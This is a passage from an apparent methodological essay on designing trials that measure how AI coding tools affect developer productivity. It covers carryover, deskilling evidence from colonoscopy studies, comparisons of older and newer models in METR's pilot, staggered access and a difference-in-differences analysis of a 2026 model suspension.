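The lower chance is just enough to make the task worth submitting. But the developer who described this kind of task to METR wrote that losing AI for it would be "painful", and people who dread a bad outcome often give it more weight than its probability justifies. Someone with a deadline on Friday cannot accept even a small chance of 20 hours' work. So a 10% chance of having to work without AI should bring in many of the moderately unpleasant tasks but probably not the worst ones, where AI may save the most time.

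Making no-AI tasks rare also wouldn't persuade people who refuse all work without AI to join, since a developer with 30 tasks would still have a 96% chance of getting at least one. Those who do join may be more tempted to drop a no-AI task when it is rare, and with only 28 such tasks in total, losing three would be serious.

METR's developers had roughly even odds of keeping AI on each task, so its data cannot show how they would respond to better odds. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some developers a 50% chance of losing AI on each task and others a 10% chance, then comparing the forecasts for the tasks each group submits. They could also set the odds by task length, with a 50% chance of losing AI on tasks forecast to take under two hours without it and a 10% chance on longer ones. As with other unequal odds, they would then have to estimate the effect separately for short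 and long tasks before averaging.

### Effects that outlast AI use

The cancellation in a crossover fails if one condition affects the next. This is called carryover. Let $\tau$ be the effect of AI on hours per task, $\pi$ the change from the first period to the second that affects everyone, and $c$ the hours that earlier AI use adds to later work without it. The difference between working with and without AI is then

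$$\text{AI first: } \tau - \pi - c, \qquad \text{AI second: } \tau + \pi,$$

and the average of the two is $\tau - c/2$. If AI saves 4 hours, but people who have just used it take an hour longer than usual without it, the trial will report a saving of 4.5 hours. If they have learned something from AI and take an hour less, it will report 3.5.

Drug trials deal with carryover by inserting a washout, a gap meant to let the first drug leave the body, but researchers often don't check that it is long enough. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 crossover trials and found no evidence that any had controlled for carryover. Only two had a washout that seemed long enough for the drug involved. *Optimizing Aggregated N-Of-1 Trial Designs for Predictive Biomarker Validation* points out that changes in behavior that a drug made possible may last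 even after the drug has gone.

Any lasting effects of using AI would mostly be on participants' behavior and knowledge. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), which describes a crossover trial of AI-assisted programming, acknowledges that participants cannot "wash out" what they have learned between tasks. Researchers could discard the first week after each switch as a washout, which would at least let people get used to the new condition. But the washout before the no-AI period would add another week without AI, increasing the burden that keeps people out of the trial.

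### The trouble with testing for carryover first

For years, many researchers used a two-stage procedure that began with a test for carryover. If the test found none, they analyzed both periods; otherwise, they used only the first, which carryover cannot affect. In 1989, the statistician Peter Freeman showed that the resulting confidence intervals contain the true effect much less often than they should.

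The procedure fails because the same chance imbalance between the groups can distort both stages. The test for carryover compares the two groups' total times over both periods. If chance puts more slow developers in the group that starts with AI, that group's total is high and the test may wrongly indicate carryover. Researchers then discard the second period and use only the first, in which the slower group worked with AI and the faster group worked without it.

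Suppose there is no carryover and AI has no effect, but developers differ greatly in speed. Researchers test for carryover at the 10% significance level and for an effect of AI at the 5% level. In the 90% of trials where they find no carryover, 5% falsely show an effect, which is 4.5% of all trials. In the other 10%, the groups are badly unbalanced, and about half falsely show an effect, which is about 5% of all trials. The total is about 9.5%, almost double the intended 5%.

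Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. A test that finds no carryover is weak evidence that there is none, because it compares different people and so has little power. It is better to decide before the trial how much carryover is plausible, design the trial to limit it, and show how the result would change if $c$ were larger. Freeman recommended a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior judgments about carryover.

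### AI-written code and what developers learn

When researchers randomize tasks within one project, a developer may have to edit by hand code that an AI wrote for an earlier task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research in which AI-written code weakened developers' understanding of their own projects and created technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on code written with AI had no more trouble than those who worked on code written without it.

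If AI-written code is harder to edit, later no-AI tasks in the same project take longer, which makes AI look better than it is. If AI has added useful tests and documentation, those tasks get faster and AI looks worse than it is, so the direction of the error is uncertain. The amount of AI-written code also matters. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although chance could explain the difference. Researchers could reduce this carryover by assigning whole projects, or separate parts of one, to each condition.

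Learning can also carry over. A developer who writes a test with AI may be able to write the next one alone, but this doesn't always happen. One participant in the first trial praised Cursor for its help with a type of test the third time they asked for it. People may also get better at using AI during a trial, so its effect would depend on when they used it. To check for this, Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight AI tasks each developer completed, and the slowdown hardly changed.

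They also raised the opposite possibility, that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their ability to work without it. A trial could then show a growing benefit from AI even if developers were no faster with it than before.

### Colonoscopy after AI

The best-known evidence for a loss of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting these growths. As part of a randomized trial, the system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

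| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The figures can be arranged as

$$\underbrace{25.3 - 22.4}_{\text{having AI on rather than off}} = \underbrace{25.3 - 28.4}_{\text{introducing AI}} + \underbrace{28.4 - 22.4}_{\text{decline without AI}},$$

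or 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. A trial run entirely after AI arrived would have found that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, when detection with AI was actually 3.1 points lower than before anyone used it. Neither of those two differences is statistically significant, so this is a better illustration of the problem than proof that AI did harm. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the gains in many earlier randomized trials, which average 8.1 points, may partly reflect worse performance without AI.

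The same distinction applies to programming. Suppose a task took a developer 10 hours before AI existed, takes them 6 with it, and would now take them 12 without it. Introducing AI cut the time by 40%, but a trial today would find a 50% reduction. A company deciding whether to cancel its subscriptions needs the 50% figure, at least for the first few months, while an economist working out how much AI has added since 2022 needs the 40%. A trial can no longer measure the 40% directly among developers who already use AI every day.

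The decline in the Polish study may have other causes. The before-and-after comparison was not randomized, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline. Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest, as one would expect if the early figures there were partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),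 warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may have concentrated less when the AI was off, which is one explanation Budzyń and colleagues consider.

A later trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of colonoscopies before AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. None of the before-and-after differences was significant.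 But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors, whose three phases took about two years.

Pedersen and colleagues think the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Performance without AI may drop while people keep switching and recover once they stop. If so, METR's randomization by task is more vulnerable to this problem than a crossover with month-long periods, because its developers could switch several times a week, while the longer periods would give them time to readjust. Evidence for any decline is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

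### Taking away a treatment that works

Medicine has a trial design, now called randomized withdrawal, for people who already receive a treatment. In *A clinical trial design avoiding undue placebo treatment* (Amery and Dony, 1975), every patient first gets the drug. Those who improve are then randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. If the drug works, the patients who switch should get worse. Amery and Dony used an angina drug as their example, and the design was meant to spare patients a long period on a placebo.

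Doctors turned to randomized withdrawal trials for childhood arthritis once they had effective drugs and could no longer easily justify giving very sick children a placebo from the start. Children whose symptoms returned in these trials could restart the drug, as *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* describes. An AI trial could similarly let developers use AI again if a project fell a set number of days behind, which would work much like a time-limited ban.

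A trial that takes AI away from a random half of its current users is a randomized withdrawal trial. It measures what people lose when they stop using AI, including any loss of skill or habit, rather than what they gained when they started.

Drug withdrawal trials and AI trials exclude different people. In a trial of aripiprazole for bipolar disorder, only 206 of the 567 patients who started the first phase completed it, and *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* argues that the results therefore cannot be generalized to most people with the disorder. Withdrawal trials keep the patients who did well on the drug, so they tend to overstate its benefit for everyone else, whereas AI trials probably understate AI's benefit because they lose the developers most attached to it. If an AI trial kept only enthusiasts, as a withdrawal trial would, developers would refuse to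 join.

### Task order and spillover

Developers in METR's first trial received their assignments in batches and chose the order themselves. Someone who did the no-AI tasks in the morning, while fresh, and the AI tasks in the evening would make AI look slower than it is. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. Randomizing the order as well as the condition would prevent this bias, but developers would have to work in an unnatural sequence.

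Spillover between tasks also distorts the recorded times when developers interrupt a no-AI task to check on agents. Suppose an AI task needs 45 minutes of a developer's attention and a no-AI task needs 60, a difference of −25%. If the developer spends 15 of those 45 minutes checking the agent while the clock is running on the no-AI task, the recorded times will be 30 minutes for the AI task and 75 for the no-AI task, a difference of −60%. Better records could fix this, but only if developers noted every interruption.

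Assigning whole days to work with or without AI, as the Polish centers did, would stop agents from running in the background of no-AI work. But programmers could save hard bugs for the AI days and would presumably spend the no-AI days on easy ones, which doctors cannot easily do because colonoscopy patients come by appointment. Researchers would therefore have to set each day's task list before revealing whether AI is allowed that day.

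Whole teams can also alternate between conditions. Under *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a reporting standard for trials of this type, researchers should state how long each period lasts and whether effects could carry over into the next. With longer periods, carryover and spillover affect a smaller share of the data, but developers have to work without AI for whole weeks or months instead of on scattered tasks, which is what many of them are least willing to accept.

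## Can a trial compare stronger AI with weaker AI, or earlier access with later?

Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be willing to work with last year's model, so a trial can give its control group an older AI system instead of no AI. Medical researchers call this an active comparator, and they adopted it when untreated control groups became hard to defend.

### How HIV research gave up the placebo

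The first successful trial of an HIV drug, in 1986, gave people with AIDS either AZT or a placebo. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of HIV treatment, reports that over 24 weeks, one of the 145 people on AZT died, compared with 19 of the 137 on the placebo. *When to start antiretroviral therapy* reports that the researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so large.

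Some participants had tried to avoid the placebo. Anthony Fauci, who led much of the US government's research on the disease, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that patients in those years could not get a new drug outside a trial. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how some participants opened their capsules and tasted them for AZT, which was bitter, or pooled pills with others so that everyone got some AZT. If everyone had pooled pills equally, both groups would have taken the same dose and the trial would have shown no effect, however well AZT worked. The large difference in deaths suggests that pooling was not very common.

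Researchers argued again about placebos after a 1994 trial showed that AZT could prevent mothers from infecting their babies. That treatment was too expensive and complicated for many poorer countries, so researchers tested simpler versions there against a placebo. *It is not just about “the trial”* explains that they chose a placebo because a simpler version might work but still look like a failure next to the full treatment. Suppose 25% of babies are infected without treatment, 15% with the simple version and 8% with the full one. The simple version prevents 40% of infections, but a trial against the full treatment would show only that almost twice as many babies are infected with the simple version. In the same way, a cheap AI tool could look poor beside the best model and still save a lot of time.

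Trials of preventive drugs changed in the same way. Regulators approved the first daily pill to prevent HIV after placebo-controlled trials, but *Promising results of HIV prevention trials highlight the benefits of collaboration* notes that later trials had to adapt as more products became available. In PURPOSE 1, a trial of lenacapavir, no one received only a placebo. The trial randomly assigned 5,338 adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda to a lenacapavir injection every six months or to one of two daily pills. *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* reports no infections among the 2,134 people on lenacapavir and 16 among the 1,068 on the older pill. PURPOSE 2 tested the same injection mainly in men who have sex with men, and *Not Today* reports two infections among 2,183 people on lenacapavir and nine among 1,088 on the older pill.

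| New infections per 100 people per year | PURPOSE 1 | PURPOSE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preventive drug (estimated) | 2.41 | 2.37 |
| Older daily pill | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| Lenacapavir | 0 | 0.10 |

The top row does not come from a randomized group. Before enrolling anyone, the researchers tested everyone who came forward for HIV and used laboratory tests to tell recent infections from old ones. If 7,500 people are uninfected and another 90 caught the virus in the past six months, the rate is roughly

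$$\frac{90}{7{,}500 \times 0.5} = 2.4 \text{ per 100 people per year}.$$

PURPOSE 1 compared lenacapavir mainly with this estimate and secondarily with the older pill, according to *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025).

An outside estimate like this can be wrong, for example because people who come for a test may be at higher risk than those who join the trial. Such an error hardly matters for lenacapavir, because zero infections would be remarkable even if the true rate were half the estimate. It matters much more for the older pill in PURPOSE 1, because the infection rate among people taking it was only 30% below the estimate. An inaccurate baseline would matter just as much when measuring a time saving of 10% to 40% from AI.

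The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that researchers choose a set of tasks, estimate as a baseline how long each would have taken an unaided person in 2022, and time people doing them with each new AI system. It estimates that testing 50 tasks that take an hour each on average would cost roughly $10,000 per system. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), which the post estimates would take 80 hours unaided.

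If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the method would double the apparent gain from AI. But the mistake would not affect a comparison between two AI systems. Suppose people need two hours with the older system and one hour with the newer. The gains over no AI are 40x and 80x if the baseline is 80 hours, and 20x and 40x if it is 40 hours, so the newer system is twice as fast either way.

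### Equal results and borrowed effects

In ICH E10, an international guideline from 2000 on choosing control groups, drug regulators explained the main weakness of active comparators. If a new drug and an old one produce the same results, both may work, or neither may have worked in that trial. In the guideline, a trial has "assay sensitivity" if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Some trials lack it, such as the many antidepressant trials that fail to show that a proven drug is better than a placebo.

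Participants could take equally long with two AI models because both models help a great deal, because neither helps, or because participants barely use them. A clear difference in completion times removes most of this doubt, since a trial that could not detect differences would be unlikely to find one.

When a trial compares a new drug only with an old one, researchers have to rely on earlier trials for the old drug's effect in order to estimate how the new drug compares with no treatment. This requires the old drug to work as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. ICH E10 therefore calls for the new trial to closely resemble the earlier ones.

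The PURPOSE trials show that constancy can fail badly. The older pill prevented about 61% of infections in PURPOSE 2 but only 30% in PURPOSE 1, relative to the estimated background rates. The pill has to be taken regularly, and many of the young women in PURPOSE 1 did not do so. An AI model's effect also depends on how people use it, so an estimate from one group of programmers may not hold for another.

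The same problem arises with AI note-taking tools, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. Some hospitals already employ human scribes for this. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study of two emergency departments in which scribes cut documentation time by 36%. If a new trial found that AI and human scribes saved the same amount of time, that would not show that AI also saves 36%, because the scribes in the new trial might be less experienced than those in the earlier study, or the doctors might have less paperwork.

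Adding a third group that gets no AI lets a trial measure each tool's effect directly, without borrowing an estimate from elsewhere. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI note-taking tools or to neither. Compared with having no tool, one tool reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5%. The other reduced it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. A trial of the two tools alone would have shown that one was about 8% faster than the other, but not whether the slower one helped.

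An AI trial could add a small no-AI group in the same way. Developers who refuse to give up AI on half their work for months might accept a one-in-ten chance of working without it for one paid day. Even a few results from this group would give a rough check on any borrowed baseline.

### METR's pilot with one fixed task

In a METR pilot published in November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model.) METR found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. METR describes notes like this one as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its other research.

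The 1.8x figure measures how quickly people reached a certain result, not how good their final result was. The next table gives invented running times for a script that initially takes 60 minutes.

| Hours of human work | Running time, older model | Running time, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 4.4 | 41 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 36 minutes | 33 minutes |

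People with the newer model get the script's run time down to 36 minutes in 4.4 hours instead of eight, so they are 1.8 times as fast. But after eight hours their script takes only 8% less time to run than the other group's, because the easy improvements are gone. A company that needs a good enough script soon would care about how fast people work, and one that will run the script thousands of times would care about the 8%.

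The speed gain could also be misleading if people with the older model got stuck. Suppose they reached 36 minutes after five hours and made no further progress. Comparing eight hours with 4.4 would still give 1.8x, but the gain in reaching 36 minutes would be only 1.1x, since one group took five hours and the other took 4.4. Researchers can check for this by comparing how long the groups took to reach several levels of performance.

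The 4.4 hours cover only active human time, not any time Fable 5 worked alone or the cost of running it.

### What a fixed task fixes

METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold it for fear of having to do it without AI. A fixed task also reduces the problem of unfinished work. Even a half-improved script has a running time, so researchers can compare running times between the two groups for everyone who stays for the eight hours.

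Always-users are also easier to recruit when the control group gets an older model, though some may still object. If a new model really cuts the time by almost half, participants lose a lot by going back to the old one and might secretly use the new one. Both models must stay available throughout the trial, which researchers cannot guarantee. Fable 5, for example, was suspended in June 2026.

A fixed task is less realistic than normal work because it is usually new to everyone, so it leaves out the knowledge that makes experts fast without AI. In a trial with a no-AI group, this would probably make AI look more useful than it is in people's normal work. In a trial of two models, the direction of the bias is less clear, because both models may help more with unfamiliar work.

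Running time is also easy to measure automatically, so an AI agent can try a change, check whether it helped and try again. Much programming work has no such clear measure. METR's Spanish-language list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, summarizes an earlier study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. A trial that relied on such tests could credit a model with work that a colleague would have to redo.

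Finally, one task says little about others. Suppose the newer model is typically 1.8 times as fast, but on most tasks its advantage is somewhere between 1.1x and 3x. On a logarithmic scale, that is a standard deviation $\sigma_T$ of about 0.5. If individual people's results vary by the same amount, $\sigma_P = 0.5$, the standard error of the average advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma_P^2}{n}},$$

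where $K$ is the number of tasks and $n$ the number of people with each model. With 20 people per model and one task, the standard error is 0.52, and the 95% interval for the average task runs from 0.6x to 5.0x. Spreading the same 40 people over ten randomly chosen tasks reduces it to 0.22, for an interval of 1.2x to 2.8x. Adding people to the single task would barely help, because the first term stays at 0.25.

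The confidence interval that researchers would normally calculate from a trial with one task doesn't account for how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, so it is correct for that task but too narrow for programming in general. Researchers who want a broader answer could draw tasks at random from a list of real work, including work that is hard to score.

### Multiplying one gain by another

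A comparison between models seems to offer a way around the no-AI condition. If an earlier trial found that the older model made people 1.3 times as fast as no AI, and the newer model makes them 1.8 times as fast as the older one, then the newer model should make them 1.3 × 1.8 = 2.34 times as fast as no AI. In symbols,

$$\frac{T_{\text{none}}}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{T_{\text{none}}}{T_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}}.$$

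This works because the time with the older model, $T_{\text{old}}$, cancels. It cancels only if it is the same in both fractions, which requires the same people, with the same skills, doing the same tasks. In the next table, which also uses invented times, $T_{\text{old}}$ differs between the two fractions.

| | No AI | Older model | Newer model | True gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
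| Bug in a familiar project | 6.5 hours | 5 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4x |
| Unfamiliar script | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4.4 hours | 3.6x |

The older model's 1.3x comes from the bug and the newer model's 1.8x from the script. Their product, 2.34x, is wrong for both tasks.

The PURPOSE trials provide a real example. In PURPOSE 2, people on lenacapavir had 0.11 times the infection rate of people on the older pill, and people on the older pill had 0.39 times the estimated background rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.04, which matches the direct comparison of lenacapavir with the background rate. But in PURPOSE 1, which tested the same older pill in different people, the pill's figure was 0.70. Using that figure instead gives 0.08, which would mean nearly twice as many infections on lenacapavir.

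People can also change between trials. Programmers who have spent another six months with AI may get more out of the older model than they did when it was new, especially if the software around it has improved. If the older model now makes them 1.5 times as fast as no AI, the newer one makes them 2.7 times as fast, and the chained estimate of 2.34x is too low. If they have also become slower without AI, today's gain is even larger.

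Chaining comparisons also compounds their chance errors. If each of two gains could be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction and the errors are independent, their product could be off by a factor of about 1.45, so 2.34x could be anywhere from 1.6x to 3.4x. A chain of four such comparisons could be off by a factor of 1.7. New models appear often, so linking back to a no-AI trial from early 2025 would require many comparisons, or a direct comparison with a model that may no longer be available.

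METR's pilot also lacks a reliable first comparison between AI and no AI to build on. The second developer trial might have provided one if fewer people had avoided the no-AI condition.

### What the 1.8x means by itself

Even without a comparison to working without AI, METR's result estimates how much faster participants worked on this task with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. A company deciding whether to pay for a newer model needs that estimate. Repeated comparisons could also show whether the improvements from one model to the next are growing or shrinking, even if the total gain from using AI remains unknown.

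The result does not show that either model is better than no AI. If the older model made people take 1.8 times as long as they would without AI, the newer one would only bring them back to their unaided speed. Such a slowdown is unlikely for a task like METR's, but not impossible, since AI did slow developers down in the first trial.

If researchers assume that the older model does not slow people down, then people must work at least 1.8 times as fast on this task with the newer model as without AI, apart from chance error. Researchers can calculate this lower bound without estimating how long people take without AI, and it also covers participants who would refuse to work without AI however much they were paid.

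### Giving everyone access at a random date

Researchers can also compare people who have a tool now with people who will get it later. In a waiting-list trial, they randomly choose half of the participants to start immediately, and the others start when the comparison is over. A stepped-wedge trial has more than two starting dates, so the group with access grows until it includes everyone. People have little reason to refuse to take part, because they never lose a tool they already have.

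Hospitals introducing AI note-taking tools are a natural setting for trials of earlier versus later access, since they often have too few licenses or trainers to start every doctor at once. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (2025), Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin access to such a tool in randomly ordered groups over 24 weeks. The clinicians reported less burnout once they had the tool, but they knew when they had it, which could have influenced their answers.

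Most evidence on these tools is weaker. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* drew on 27 sources, only two of which were randomized trials. Another review, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, shows why a comparison group matters. Among 12 dermatologists, daily documentation time fell by 22%, from 90 minutes to 70, after they began using an AI tool. But a study of 3,442 doctors also tracked colleagues who did not use the tool. Users' time per appointment fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, and non-users' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Something other than AI was evidently making both groups faster, so AI can account for only about 0.2 of the 0.5 minutes that users saved. Even that figure is uncertain, because the doctors were not randomly assigned to use the tool.

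The next table shows how random starting dates deal with this, using invented figures for the minutes that three groups of doctors spend on each note. Everyone gets 0.1 minutes faster every six weeks, and AI saves another 0.5 minutes. Bold figures mark the periods with AI.

| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5.3 | **4.7** | **4.6** | **4.5** |
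| Group 2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | **4.6** | **4.5** |
| Group 3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | **4.5** |

In weeks 7 to 12, Group 1 takes 0.5 minutes less than the two groups still waiting for AI, which is the true effect. Group 1's own time falls by 0.8 minutes over the whole trial, which exaggerates the effect. Researchers usually combine all the periods in a regression that allows for differences between groups and between periods. The final period contributes little by itself, because nobody is left without AI.

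That regression can go badly wrong if people need time to learn the tool. It assumes that AI saves the same amount from the first week on. If AI actually saves $s_1$ minutes in a group's first period of use, $s_2$ in its second and $s_3$ in its third, then in this design the regression estimates

$$1.2\,s_1 + 0.1\,s_2 - 0.3\,s_3.$$

Suppose the saving grows from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 minutes. The average over all the periods with AI is 0.4 minutes, but the regression gives only 0.05 because it puts a negative weight on $s_3$. When Group 3 starts using AI, the regression partly compares it with Group 1, which is still improving, and treats that improvement as something that would have happened anyway. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the effect separately for each length of use.

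Waiting can also change how people work. Suppose programmers finish 10 tasks every six weeks without AI and 12 with it, a gain of 20%. If those on the waiting list put off two tasks until they have AI, they finish only eight, and the gain appears to be 50%. Doctors are less likely to cause this problem, because they cannot leave a patient's notes for six weeks.

### When people can buy the tool themselves

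These trials need a waiting group that really has no AI. A hospital can largely ensure this, because it controls which software connects to its patient records. Companies could do the same with GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, but a programmer today can buy a coding agent in a few minutes.

Suppose tasks take 10 hours without AI and 6 with it. If nobody on the waiting list has AI, the trial measures the true saving of 40%. If 85% of the waiting group have bought their own, the group averages 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 10 = 6.6 hours, and the measured saving falls to 9%. The trial is then an encouragement trial, with early access as the encouragement. It can identify the effect of AI only for compliers, who in this case are people who would use a free tool but not buy one.

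Researchers could forbid people on the waiting list to use AI, but that would recreate the no-AI condition that participants refuse. Promising them a free subscription might persuade some to put off buying one for a few weeks. The promise would not persuade people who already use AI every day, because they would have to give it up first.

Random starting dates still work for unreleased models. Before releasing a new model, an AI company could give its own engineers access in random order over several weeks, while those still waiting kept using the current model. The engineers would do their ordinary work, so the trial would avoid the artificial task in METR's pilot, and none of them would have to work without AI. The trial would again compare a newer model with an older one, and several weeks might be too short for people to learn what the new model does well.

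## What do bans, outages and staggered adoption show?

In June 2026, a US export control order cut off every customer of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Events like this are natural experiments, meaning changes in access to AI that researchers did not arrange and users did not choose. A forced loss of access can affect always-users, who would never volunteer to go without AI. But nobody assigns the loss at random, so researchers have to find a comparison group and justify their choice.

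### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one country bans AI and its neighbor does not. The table gives invented averages for the number of tasks developers finish each week.

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Neighboring country | 8 | 7 | −1 |

A before-and-after comparison in the first country would blame the ban for the loss of three tasks, although developers next door also slowed down. A comparison of the two countries during the ban would show no effect at all, because it ignores the fact that developers in the first country normally finish more. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

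$$(7 - 10) - (7 - 8) = -2.$$

By this estimate, losing AI costs two tasks a week.

The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the ban both would have changed by the same amount (the parallel-trends assumption). If a public holiday in the first country accounts for one of its three lost tasks, the true effect of the ban is −1 task. The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in tasks or percentages. The neighbor's output fell by 12.5%, and the same percentage fall would have left the first country at 8.75 tasks, which makes the effect −1.75.

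Researchers can't test the assumption directly because they can't observe what would have happened without the ban. They can check whether the groups' outcomes moved together before the ban, or run a placebo test that looks for an "effect" between two periods when access did not change.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The order ended access on June 12, and access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used public records on GitHub, where Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. The study followed 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

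The outcome was the share of pull requests merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. In simplified notation, Hua's model is

$$M_{it} = a_i + d_t + F_i\,(b\,\text{Before}_t + c\,\text{First}_t + r\,\text{Return}_t) + e_{it},$$

where $M_{it}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ was merged in time and 0 if not. The term $a_i$ absorbs lasting differences between developers, $d_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone on a given day, and $e_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $F_i$ is 1 for Fable 5 users and 0 for the comparison group. The terms in brackets mark the two weeks before the release, the first three days of access and the two weeks after access returned, so $b$, $c$ and $r$ compare each of these periods with the suspension. The main estimate is the average of $c$ and $r$.

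The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8, but Hua concludes that this lead did not result in more finished work.

The timing is a strength. Users lost and regained access on dates unrelated to anyone's project, so any other cause would have to affect only Fable 5 users, start on June 12 and stop on July 1. The placebo test is less reassuring. It compares the two weeks before the release with the suspension, and since nobody had Fable 5 in either period, the difference should be about zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

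The trial of Fable 5 was also mild, for three reasons. First, its users lost one model and kept the others. During the suspension, 74.6% of their recorded pull requests named Opus 4.8. The estimate therefore measures the benefit of one strong model over another, as a randomized comparison of models does. It does not show how these developers would do without AI.

Second, they had had Fable 5 for only three days, which is little time to learn what a new model does well or to give it different work. When access returned, only 26.9% of their pull requests named it, compared with 82.3% in the first three days, perhaps partly because subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7. Across the two periods of access, use averaged 54 points higher than during the suspension. Hua divides the estimated effect of access by that gap, as in an encouragement trial,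 and gets an effect of 2.7 points per pull request that actually used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Third, the merge rate had little room to rise. During the suspension, 91.8% of the changes these developers opened were merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 8 points. Hua's interval extends to 4.3 points, so the data cannot rule out that Fable 5 would have gotten about half of the remaining changes merged in that time.

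A merge is also a weak test of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The merge rate does not measure speed either, since a developer will merge a change whether it took one hour or two. Hua's result therefore does not conflict with METR's 1.8x speedup from Fable 5 over the older Opus 4.6.

The number of pull requests would be more informative, since it has no ceiling. Fable 5 users opened 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so they did not slow down when they lost the model. But there is no good comparison group for this outcome. Among a sample of the control developers, the figure fell from 6.5 to 4.1 and then to 3.4, which Hua traces to the way the sample was drawn. Taken at face value, the first two periods would imply that losing Fable 5 *raised* output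 by

$$(5.0 - 4.8) - (4.1 - 6.5) = 2.6$$

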